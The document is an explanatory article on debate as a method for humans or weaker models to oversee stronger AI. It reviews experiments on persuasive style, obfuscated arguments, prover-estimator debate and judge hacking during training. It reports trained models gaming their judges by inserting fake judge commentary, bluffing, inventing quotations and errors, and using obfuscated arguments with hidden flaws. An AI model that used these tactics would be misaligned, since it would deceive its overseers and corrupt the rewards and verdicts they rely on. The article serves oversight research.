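| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, and the differences between the styles could easily be due to chance. Verbosity is also an imperfect test of style because the longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, which judges may have been right to consider. The estimate for fallacies is especially uncertain because Danry and colleagues found that invalid reasoning made false explanations of false headlines less convincing.

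The debates without any special style make the overall result less clear. People chose the first speaker in 70.8% of them, slightly more often than when the first speaker used a style. On these figures, using a style gave the first speaker no advantage but gained the second speaker 21 percentage points. However, only 72 people judged these debates, so the 70.8% has a margin of error of about ten points. The evidence that verdicts change when a style moves from one speaker to the other is therefore stronger than the evidence about the effect of adding a style to a debate that had none.

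The researchers kept a styled debate only if, compared with the plain version, it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using the style and moved none away from it. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates whose style had already swayed at least one model, and a typical wordy or jargon-filled argument might have less effect. Still, debaters that practise against a model judge would undergo a similar selection, and the experiment suggests that what they learned could also work on people.

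### A debate in which truth had no advantage

Judges were right only 51% of the time in the plain debates and 52% of the time across all debates. The experiment therefore measured the effect of style in debates from which judges learned almost nothing about who was guilty.

This was partly a result of the design. For each story, Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. The debaters also had to argue from a prepared plan, so the honest one could not search the story for the best answer to its opponent. In one story, a necklace disappeared at a party. The culprit wore shoes with pointed heels, which left marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 people who cited physical evidence for their verdict, 29 were right. Of the other 16, many of whom focused on the colonel's opportunity to hide the necklace,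 only four were right.

Speaking order mattered more than style. In the plain debates, judges were 75% accurate when the honest side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

Most participants didn't recognise the styles. Of those who read a styled debate, 55% said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% correctly identified the side using the style. These participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a style may protect people from it. But participants were asked about bias only after giving their verdicts, so they may instead have been more willing to call the side they had rejected biased.

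Judges who said they knew a style well were just as likely as other judges to choose the side using it. Those who reported a lot of experience with detective stories were 42% accurate, compared with 58% for those who reported little. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, so discarding uncertain verdicts would not have helped here, although it did in the experiment on new technologies.

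### Why correction does not remove the effect of style

If a judge thinks supersonic airliners never existed, an honest debater can correct them by mentioning Concorde. But jargon or extra length can make an argument seem stronger without adding a false statement for the opponent to refute. A judge can therefore learn the missing fact and still give too much weight to the more impressive speech.

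The effect of a debater's style may be similar in size to the benefit of having an opponent. The average effect of a style was 0.37 on the log-odds scale. If it were the same in the experiment on new technologies, accuracy after debate would fall from 58.6% to 49.5% if only the dishonest side used the style, and rise to about 67% if only the honest side did. The fall would cancel nearly all of the benefit of having an opponent.

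Style would reduce accuracy less if judges had better evidence. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges could trust the quotations and were 84% accurate. The same shift in favour of the dishonest side would lower their accuracy only to about 78%. These calculations apply an effect from one task to another, so they indicate only its likely size.

Liu and colleagues also gave the opponent no chance to respond to the style. They rewrote only one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so nobody pointed out the fallacies or translated the jargon into ordinary language. An opponent who could do this might reduce the style's effect, if the judge accepted the criticism. A better test would let the plain side reply to the rewritten speeches.

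The experiment also didn't include debates in which both sides used a style. If both debaters used the same style equally well, the effects might cancel out and leave accuracy unchanged. Style would then favour the dishonest debater only if that debater used it better, or if it worked better for false answers than for true ones. Liu and colleagues found an effect when one side used a style, but their experiment was too small to show whether style helps dishonest debaters more than honest ones.

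They suggest borrowing methods from courts and competitive debating, such as checklists that make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before choosing a winner. Their participants' explanations give this some support. People who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. But much of the difference came from the necklace story. In the story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence were right less often than the others (63% against 76%). People who cited physical evidence also chose the side using a style 69% of the time, so presentation could still sway them.

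## Arguments too long or complicated to check

In most of the experiments so far, the honest debater could find the flaw in the opposing case, and the hard part was convincing the judge. But when an argument is long or technical, an honest debater may know its conclusion is false and be unable to find the mistake. Researchers at OpenAI encountered this problem when they had people debate physics questions.

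### Dishonest tactics in physics debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe debates they held in the second half of 2019. They took the questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The debaters understood the problems well and the judges did not, so the capability gap was between people.

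The team first planned to have crowdworkers judge free-form debates, in which the debaters alternated statements of up to 350 characters. They meant to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The single explanation is a simple form of consultancy. They dropped this plan because crowdworkers rushed, and because debates did not work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

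The researchers aimed for judges to choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They looked for ways a dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to block them, and tried again. They report no accuracy figures, so their work shows which tactics a dishonest debater can use, but not how often those tactics succeed.

Dishonest debaters sometimes evaded questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges lost track of which questions the debaters had answered, and both sides tended to repeat their most compelling points. Dishonest debaters also used individually true statements to break a problem down in a misleading way. Honest debaters seemed to do worse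 when they had to spend the debate attacking that breakdown instead of building their own case.

The team responded with a stricter format. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the only topic of the next round, and the dispute keeps narrowing until the debaters reach a set limit or have nothing left to contest. Whoever the judge decides won the final round wins the debate. As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. Later experiments with language models mostly used the earlier free-form format, which is also the subject of *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* by Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026).

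Dishonest debaters could gain more from ambiguity in the stricter format. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over." "Its displacement" could mean that of the ice alone, which does increase, or that of the ice and the trapped air together, which does not. The water spills over only if the total increases. The dishonest debater could use the first meaning to defend the claim about displacement and the second to defend the claim about spilling. With 250 characters per argument, the honest debater struggled to explain the switch.

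The researchers therefore added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved earlier in the debate. Because the copy was saved before the current claim came into dispute, it can't choose its definitions to suit that dispute. If it says that displacement refers to the ice alone, the honest debater disputes the claim about spilling. If it says that displacement includes the air, the honest debater disputes the claim that displacement increases. If several copies give conflicting answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Language models are easy to copy, but with human debaters the team had to approximate this by returning to the earlier point whenever an answer surprised the other side and replaying the debate from there.

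*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes further repairs. If a set of true claims is misleading as a whole, the honest debater can dispute whether the claims support the conclusion. The rules also changed how probabilities are scored. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the forecast closer to the outcome wins, the exaggeration wins 98% of the time. Under the new scoring, the dishonest debater's losses in the other 2% of cases outweigh its gains in the 98%.

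### Recursive debate and hidden flaws

In a recursive debate, each round replaces a claim with one of the smaller claims that support it, as in the prime-counting example from the 2018 proposal. If the last claim is sound, the judge trusts the rest of the argument.

That inference works only if the opponent would have found any flaw in the argument. Barnes and Christiano discovered that a dishonest debater can often prevent the opponent from finding one by using an obfuscated argument, which has many steps and only a few errors. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the errors are.

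Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, only one of which is wrong. If the honest debater disputes a step at random, it picks the flawed step 1% of the time. In the other 99% of debates, the judge examines a correct step and the dishonest debater wins. Halving the argument in each round doesn't help, because the honest debater then has to guess the right half about seven times in a row.

The dishonest debater can construct such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. To defend a false claim F, it picks a related statement A that is as likely to be true as false. It then makes two claims:

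1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can support each claim with another pair built in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After seven levels there are 128 claims, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

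A similar problem arises with very large numbers. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into two ranges and claiming that neither range contains an actual factor. To always tell which claim is false, an honest debater would need to be able to find the factors, which is far too hard for large enough numbers.

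A more natural case came up in the physics debates, in a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Barnes, who was playing both sides, believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

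Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their evidence therefore shows that debaters can use the tactic on many questions, at least against people, but not how often a capable opponent would find the flaw.

### Why the honest side cannot just point to the length

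True conclusions often need long arguments too, so an honest debater who tells the judge to distrust any argument with so many steps could also be counting against honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for comparison, and some had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. An error in any one of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, and the doubts are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 37%.

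A dishonest debater can also attack a sound argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then hears the same dispute as before, in which one side says the argument is sound and the other says it contains an error nobody can locate. Checking a few steps is unlikely to show the judge which side is right, because even an argument with one flaw in 100 steps has 99 correct ones.

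Checking a few steps therefore tells the judge very little. Suppose that the judge initially gives equal chances to a sound argument and one with a single flaw. After checking k different steps and finding them all correct,

probability that the argument is sound = 100 / (200 − k).

Ten checks raise this probability from 50% to 53%, and 50 checks raise it to 67%. To be 90% sure, the judge has to check 89 of the 100 steps, which defeats the purpose of following a single path.

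No simple rule about the burden of proof solves this problem. If judges accept any argument in which nobody has found a flaw, dishonest debaters win with obfuscated arguments. If judges reject such arguments for being long, honest debaters can't establish anything that needs a long argument.

The honest debater could instead try to convince the judge that the opponent would have found an error if there were one. This might work in the example with large numbers, because the honest debater can explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. In physics, however, an expert may distrust an argument because similar approaches have led to trouble before. Barnes said in a 2021 interview with Filan that debate is extremely inefficient for this kind of knowledge. The judge would need to go through all the past cases to verify that a rule of thumb has always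 worked.

The honest debater can't rely on a dishonest argument looking contrived, either, because an honest argument may also have little to do with how the debater reached the answer. Experts often reach a conclusion through intuition or specialised concepts and then have to construct a different, longer argument for a layperson.

### Writing out every step

One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, one debater sets out its reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can check every step and point to the wrong one, and a person then judges only that step. In the example with 100 steps, the honest debater no longer has to guess, because a person could judge each step and the theory assumes that both debaters can predict the person's verdict.

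The name refers to efficiency for both the debaters and the judge. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T steps to solve it and win the debate. The number of human judgements stays constant, however large T is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. A person would need to examine only a small, fixed number of sentences, even if the contract became much longer.

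But doubly-efficient debate still requires an AI system to write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can judge may be far too long for the system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. A single expert concept might replace thousands of elementary steps. Recursive debate was attractive because it promised to skip most of those steps, and doubly-efficient debate gives up that advantage so that the honest debater doesn't have to guess.

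### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion but changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities, not find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first released the protocol in 2025 and later corrected an error in its main theorem.

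1. The prover answers a question yes or no.
2. The estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. The closer this is to the prover's answer, the more the prover earns on average.
3. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few sub-claims that would settle it.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely each combination of them is to be true.
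5. The protocol calculates what these new probabilities imply about the original question and compares the result with the estimator's earlier answer. The prover gains if the difference is in the direction it predicted and loses if it is in the other direction.
6. The prover chooses the sub-claim where it thinks the estimator is most wrong, and steps 3 to 5 repeat for that sub-claim.
7. In the last round, a person judges a simple claim, and the protocol compares the estimator's probability with that verdict.

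The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so the prover can benefit from an obfuscated argument only if it knows where the estimator's probabilities are wrong and in which direction.

Consider the false conclusion that rests on 100 steps again, and for simplicity treat them all as sub-claims in one round. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99%. These estimates are consistent because the estimator is sure that exactly one step is wrong. The prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, which happens 99% of the time, the prover gains 0.01. If the step is the false one, the prover loses 0.99. On average, the prover gains

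0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

In ordinary recursive debate, the dishonest side wins this argument 99% of the time. Here it gains nothing because it knows no more than the estimator about where the flaw is.

### What the stability condition rules out

The same estimates can hurt an honest prover. Suppose all 100 steps are right, but the estimator's probabilities imply that one of them must be wrong. Its probability for the conclusion is off by 100 percentage points, but its probability for each step is off by only one point, so the honest prover can gain just 0.01 by disputing a step.

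Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. Suppose that each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of differing from its true value. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

When ρ is small, small errors in the sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. In the argument with 100 essential steps, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be false, so ρ is 100.

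Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence are more stable. For example, an argument might conclude that most studies support a drug because 400 of 600 found that it works. To remove that majority, 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong. If 100 are wrong but nobody knows which, each of the 400 has a 25% chance of being wrong. The conclusion is then certain to change, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4.

The protocol has two guarantees. In both, d is the number of levels of sub-claims.

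- An honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim correctly expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small allowance. This estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, and the limit holds even if the argument is unstable.

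A prover therefore does best by answering correctly, as long as it has stable arguments for nearly all the questions. If it has only unstable arguments, it may lose even when it is right, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer error.

The protocol places the burden of proof on the side making the argument and accepts a true conclusion only if its support is robust enough. It doesn't find hidden flaws. Many mathematical proofs fail this test because a single wrong step can invalidate them. The researchers suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate for the less precise ones.

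Stability also affects how many debates training needs. In an ordinary recursive debate with three levels and ten sub-claims per level, an opponent who picks sub-claims at random would find a single hidden flaw about once in 1,000 debates. In prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d, which is 64 for three levels if ρ is 4.

These guarantees may be hard to achieve in practice. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one can't be run because it requires the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size also grows about eightfold with each additional sub-claim per level, so the prover can use only a few at a time. The results concern average earnings over many questions, so the judge could still reach the wrong verdict in any particular debate.

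### Training language models on the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in this way in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They used questions from QuALITY, and both the prover and the estimator could read the story. Most of the work used two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but they also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge and checked each final claim several times.

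The estimator was updated after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover was updated with reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. This schedule follows the theory, under which the estimator should have time to adapt before the prover changes again.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities continued to fluctuate widely. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a published debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it had access to the story.

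Guan and Hou conclude that several of the theory's assumptions did not hold: the estimator was not well calibrated, the arguments were not stable, neither model learned a good response to the other, and the checks on the final claims were unreliable. They call this a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn by gradual adjustment, rather than an effect of small models.

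The experiment doesn't establish that much. A run of 100 batches gave the prover only about 20 updates, and the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to run 120 batches. The prover barely changed, so the experiment can't show how it would eventually behave under these incentives. The reward scheme also differed from the theory. The researchers trained the estimator to match the checkers' verdicts instead of making it lose whatever the prover gained. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol, and they list small models and shallow debates among their limitations.

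These experiments also didn't test obfuscation. The debates had few levels, and nobody built arguments with hidden flaws. The models failed at an earlier step because they couldn't break a claim into relevant parts. Larger models might manage that, but an informative test of obfuscation would still need arguments with known flaws that are hard to locate, and a measure of how often the prover benefits from them.

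### Mistakes that a debater can predict

Even when debaters can find every flaw, debate still depends on the judge ruling correctly on the final claim. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point for debate. Recursive debate is especially vulnerable because the ruling on one small claim decides the outcome.

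Suppose the judge gets 1% of simple claims wrong, and an honest debater has a sound argument with 100 steps. If the dishonest debater can't predict the judge's errors, it wins 1% of the time, whichever step it disputes. If it can predict them, it wins whenever the judge would get at least one step wrong, which is true of 63% of such arguments if the errors are independent.

The dishonest debater can also choose its own sub-claims, so it can steer the debate towards a subject that most people reliably get wrong, where a larger jury would not help. Cross-examination wouldn't prevent this, because the debater's answers could all be consistent with each other.

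The theorems about debate define the correct answer as what people would conclude if they judged every step, so an error people make consistently counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future protocols. They also note that prover-estimator debate lacks the 2018 proposal's exchange of arguments and counterarguments. In that exchange, an honest debater who knew the judge was about to make a common mistake could at least try to explain it.

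## Training and selecting debaters to win

Most of the language models in the experiments so far had no training in debate. They argued as their prompts instructed and were not rewarded for learning a particular judge's weaknesses. Under the 2018 proposal, the judge's verdicts determine the debaters' rewards, so training makes any argument that wins more common. If a judge tends to believe long or emphatic speeches, an untrained debater benefits only by chance, while a trained one can learn to produce such speeches every time. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

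Two earlier experiments trained debaters to argue about stories hidden from the judge. Radhakrishnan's debaters learned a trick that stopped working once the judge was trained too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that training the debaters made judges four percentage points more accurate. The debaters in both experiments defended assigned answers. In several experiments from 2026, a proposer writes its own solution and a critic attacks it. These experiments mainly measure whether the proposer's solutions improve, because developers would later use the trained model without the critic or the judge.

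### Training with no opponent

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The reward was a fixed judge's confidence that a solution was correct, and the judge did not see the official answer. These are the results for the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, after 150 training steps:

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted: before, after | Solutions that were correct: before, after |
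|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68%, 100% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |

Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points at any stage of training. The 7B judge accepted one solution with a simple addition error, in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

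When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused its failure to improve under them. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The short training may therefore explain why the smaller model didn't improve under the judges, but it doesn't explain why that model collapsed to 2%.

Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were fooled less often in the end (a correlation of −0.69 across the pairings). The gap in ability between judge and model had no clear effect. This fits the idea that a judge's own ability matters more than the gap, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two effects. Almost all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the models.

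Adding more judges may not solve the problem. In another 2026 experiment on school mathematics, training raised a judge's pass rate from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%, and a strict panel of three judges still accepted 55% of the errors. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's solution cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1%. But this works only for problems the judge can solve, where debate is least useful.

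### Training a critic alongside the proposer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, tests whether a critic can prevent reward hacking. The researchers trained a model in about the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model started out slightly less accurate than the judge and soon surpassed it.

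One model played both proposer and critic. The judge read the solution and a short critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the official answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

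| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Official answers | 77.3% |

Using unrounded figures, the critic recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the official answers. A two-point improvement lies behind this percentage, so it is sensitive to small errors. If the true peak with a critic were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the critic would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, and the figure for official answers comes from a single run.

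The researchers put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. A developer without official answers can't tell when accuracy is highest, so a method that requires stopping training at that point is of little use.

The judge also stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth:

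MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, its verdicts are 78% accurate and the MCC is 0.44. If it later accepts 68 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 71%, but the MCC falls to 0.15 because the judge now accepts almost everything.

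The critic may not be the only cause of this stability. When training with a critic, the researchers used a learning rate four times lower than without one, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning could also have delayed judge hacking. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so none of them tested the lower rate.

### How the proposer won with wrong answers

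Without a critic, the proposer learned to influence the verdict rather than improve the mathematics. It adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed. It also added commentary that seemed to come from the judge or a critic. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the proposer's steps.

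With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other habits. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

Two other attempts to help the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, judge hacking began sooner than with a single solution. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

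Persuasion also seems to transfer between problems more easily than mathematical skill. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model rewarded for matching official answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The gap in reward was smaller for the model trained with a judge. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of problems, while mathematical methods are more specific. If so, a model could learn habits from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use them on every problem.

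### The critic's bluffs and the word limit

The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. A post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although the critic became more aggressive at 150 words and sometimes dominated.

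Even with a limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In one version, the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely later, because its reward depended only on the judge rejecting the solution.

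The researchers think that debate training leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the debaters. A word limit is a crude restraint that also stops the critic from properly explaining subtle errors, which are probably the ones the judge most needs help with.

The critic also has the advantage of writing second, so the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. The researchers see some merit in this because it pushes the proposer to write very convincing solutions from the start.

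### Rebuttals and weak judges

To see whether a weaker judge needs a longer debate, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to exploit this judge. A critic helped, and adding a rebuttal raised the model's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary tests.

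The debates were poor. With the weakened judge and no rebuttal, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. When the proposer could reply, it wrote in capitals and accused the critic of bad faith. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, untrained debaters' replies had made almost no difference to verdicts, so this result is some of the best evidence that replies can be useful. It concerns their effect on training, which the earlier experiment did not measure.

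### Knowing the truth and conveying it

The critic may have bluffed because it could not tell which solutions were wrong. To check this, the researchers fixed the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the official answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict.

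So the critic could learn to recognise wrong solutions but had difficulty convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy to learn from. The rules probably added to the difficulty, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. A judge who accepts that a step is wrong still has to work out the answer, which the 2018 rules did not require.

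This weakens the case for debate more than the 45% figure suggests. If a critic trying to convey the truth makes slow progress, one rewarded only for rejections will often find it easier to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Prompts to mislead

The researchers also instructed the debaters to mislead. The proposer, told to give wrong answers, began with much lower accuracy. At first it jumped to wrong results without explanation and sometimes revealed the instruction. During training with the normal judge, it eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as without the instruction. Solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward than defending a deliberate mistake.

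In one version with the weakened judge, the critic also had instructions to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. It invented arithmetic errors, which the judge often accepted as real, and training did not correct this. The proposer's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

The researchers call this a mild test. A prompt is easy to override, and a model that had acquired deceptive aims in earlier training might behave differently. The two debaters could also cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers plan to start with models that are not yet inclined to cooperate this way and to train them in a way that discourages it.

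### Better answers from worse verdicts

A smaller 2026 experiment also found that the proposer can improve while the judge gets worse. Researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters as both proposer and critic on harder competition problems from the MATH dataset. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer of two debate formats, the proposer could answer the critique, but the critic had the last word.

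After about 50 training steps in this format, the judge began rejecting many more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution in its first speech, then called it incorrect in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics worked more slowly on a stronger judge, which was the same Qwen3 model as the debaters.

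Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker judge, training with a critic made the proposer more accurate than training without one, but less accurate than training on the official answers. This evidence is preliminary because each result comes from a single run and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. With the stronger judge, which could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, all the methods did about equally well.

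The proposer can improve under an unreliable judge because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose that 90 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who accepts them all is right 90% of the time, but every solution gets the same reward, so the proposer learns nothing. Another judge, swayed by the critic, accepts only 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. This judge is right only 27.5% of the time, but correct solutions get four times as much reward on average as wrong ones.

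Giving correct solutions more reward on average is not always enough. If even a few kinds of wrong solution earn more than correct ones, the model will tend to discover them during training and produce them often, as the DeepMind model did when it had no critic.

For the same reason, the DeepMind researchers accept a critic that lies. They compare it to a lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. At the end of training they keep only the proposer's first answer, so they mostly don't mind what the critic says if the answers are accurate. This defence does not cover debates that people use to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Those people rely on the judge's verdict, so a judge who rejects most correct solutions is nearly useless to them.

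Debate training reduced judge hacking in one experiment and increased it in the other, and critique length may be part of the reason. The smaller experiment allowed speeches of up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, while the DeepMind critic had at most 150 words and no second speech. The DeepMind researchers instead suggest that the difference comes from the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this led its trainers to limit how long it could reason.

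The paper on the smaller experiment proposes making both sides write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is false. It does not establish whether such repairs would produce a robust format or whether new tricks would keep appearing.

### Selecting the strongest critiques

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so in 2026 the AI safety research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to estimate which parts of a debate help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After each exchange, an open model estimated the probability that the solution was correct. This took about 52,500 calls to Claude per question and cost roughly $500.

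With all the scores available, the researchers could calculate the effect of selection without generating anything more. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among 50, then drawing n solutions at random and keeping the best one selects it with probability

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being selected, while raising n to 10 gives the judge's favourite an 18% chance. The same formula in reverse selects the critiques that lower the judge's score most. The researchers could therefore strengthen the proposer and the critic separately, which is difficult in ordinary training.

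The 28 main questions came from programming, ARC puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. On programming questions without a critic, selecting solutions the judge liked lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Adding a rebuttal helped further in programming and puzzles but hurt in the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more room to think worked better than a debate.

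On all three tasks, an ordinary critic prompted to attack every solution was about as useful as a more persuasive one selected for success. The data can't rule out small differences, partly because the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger.

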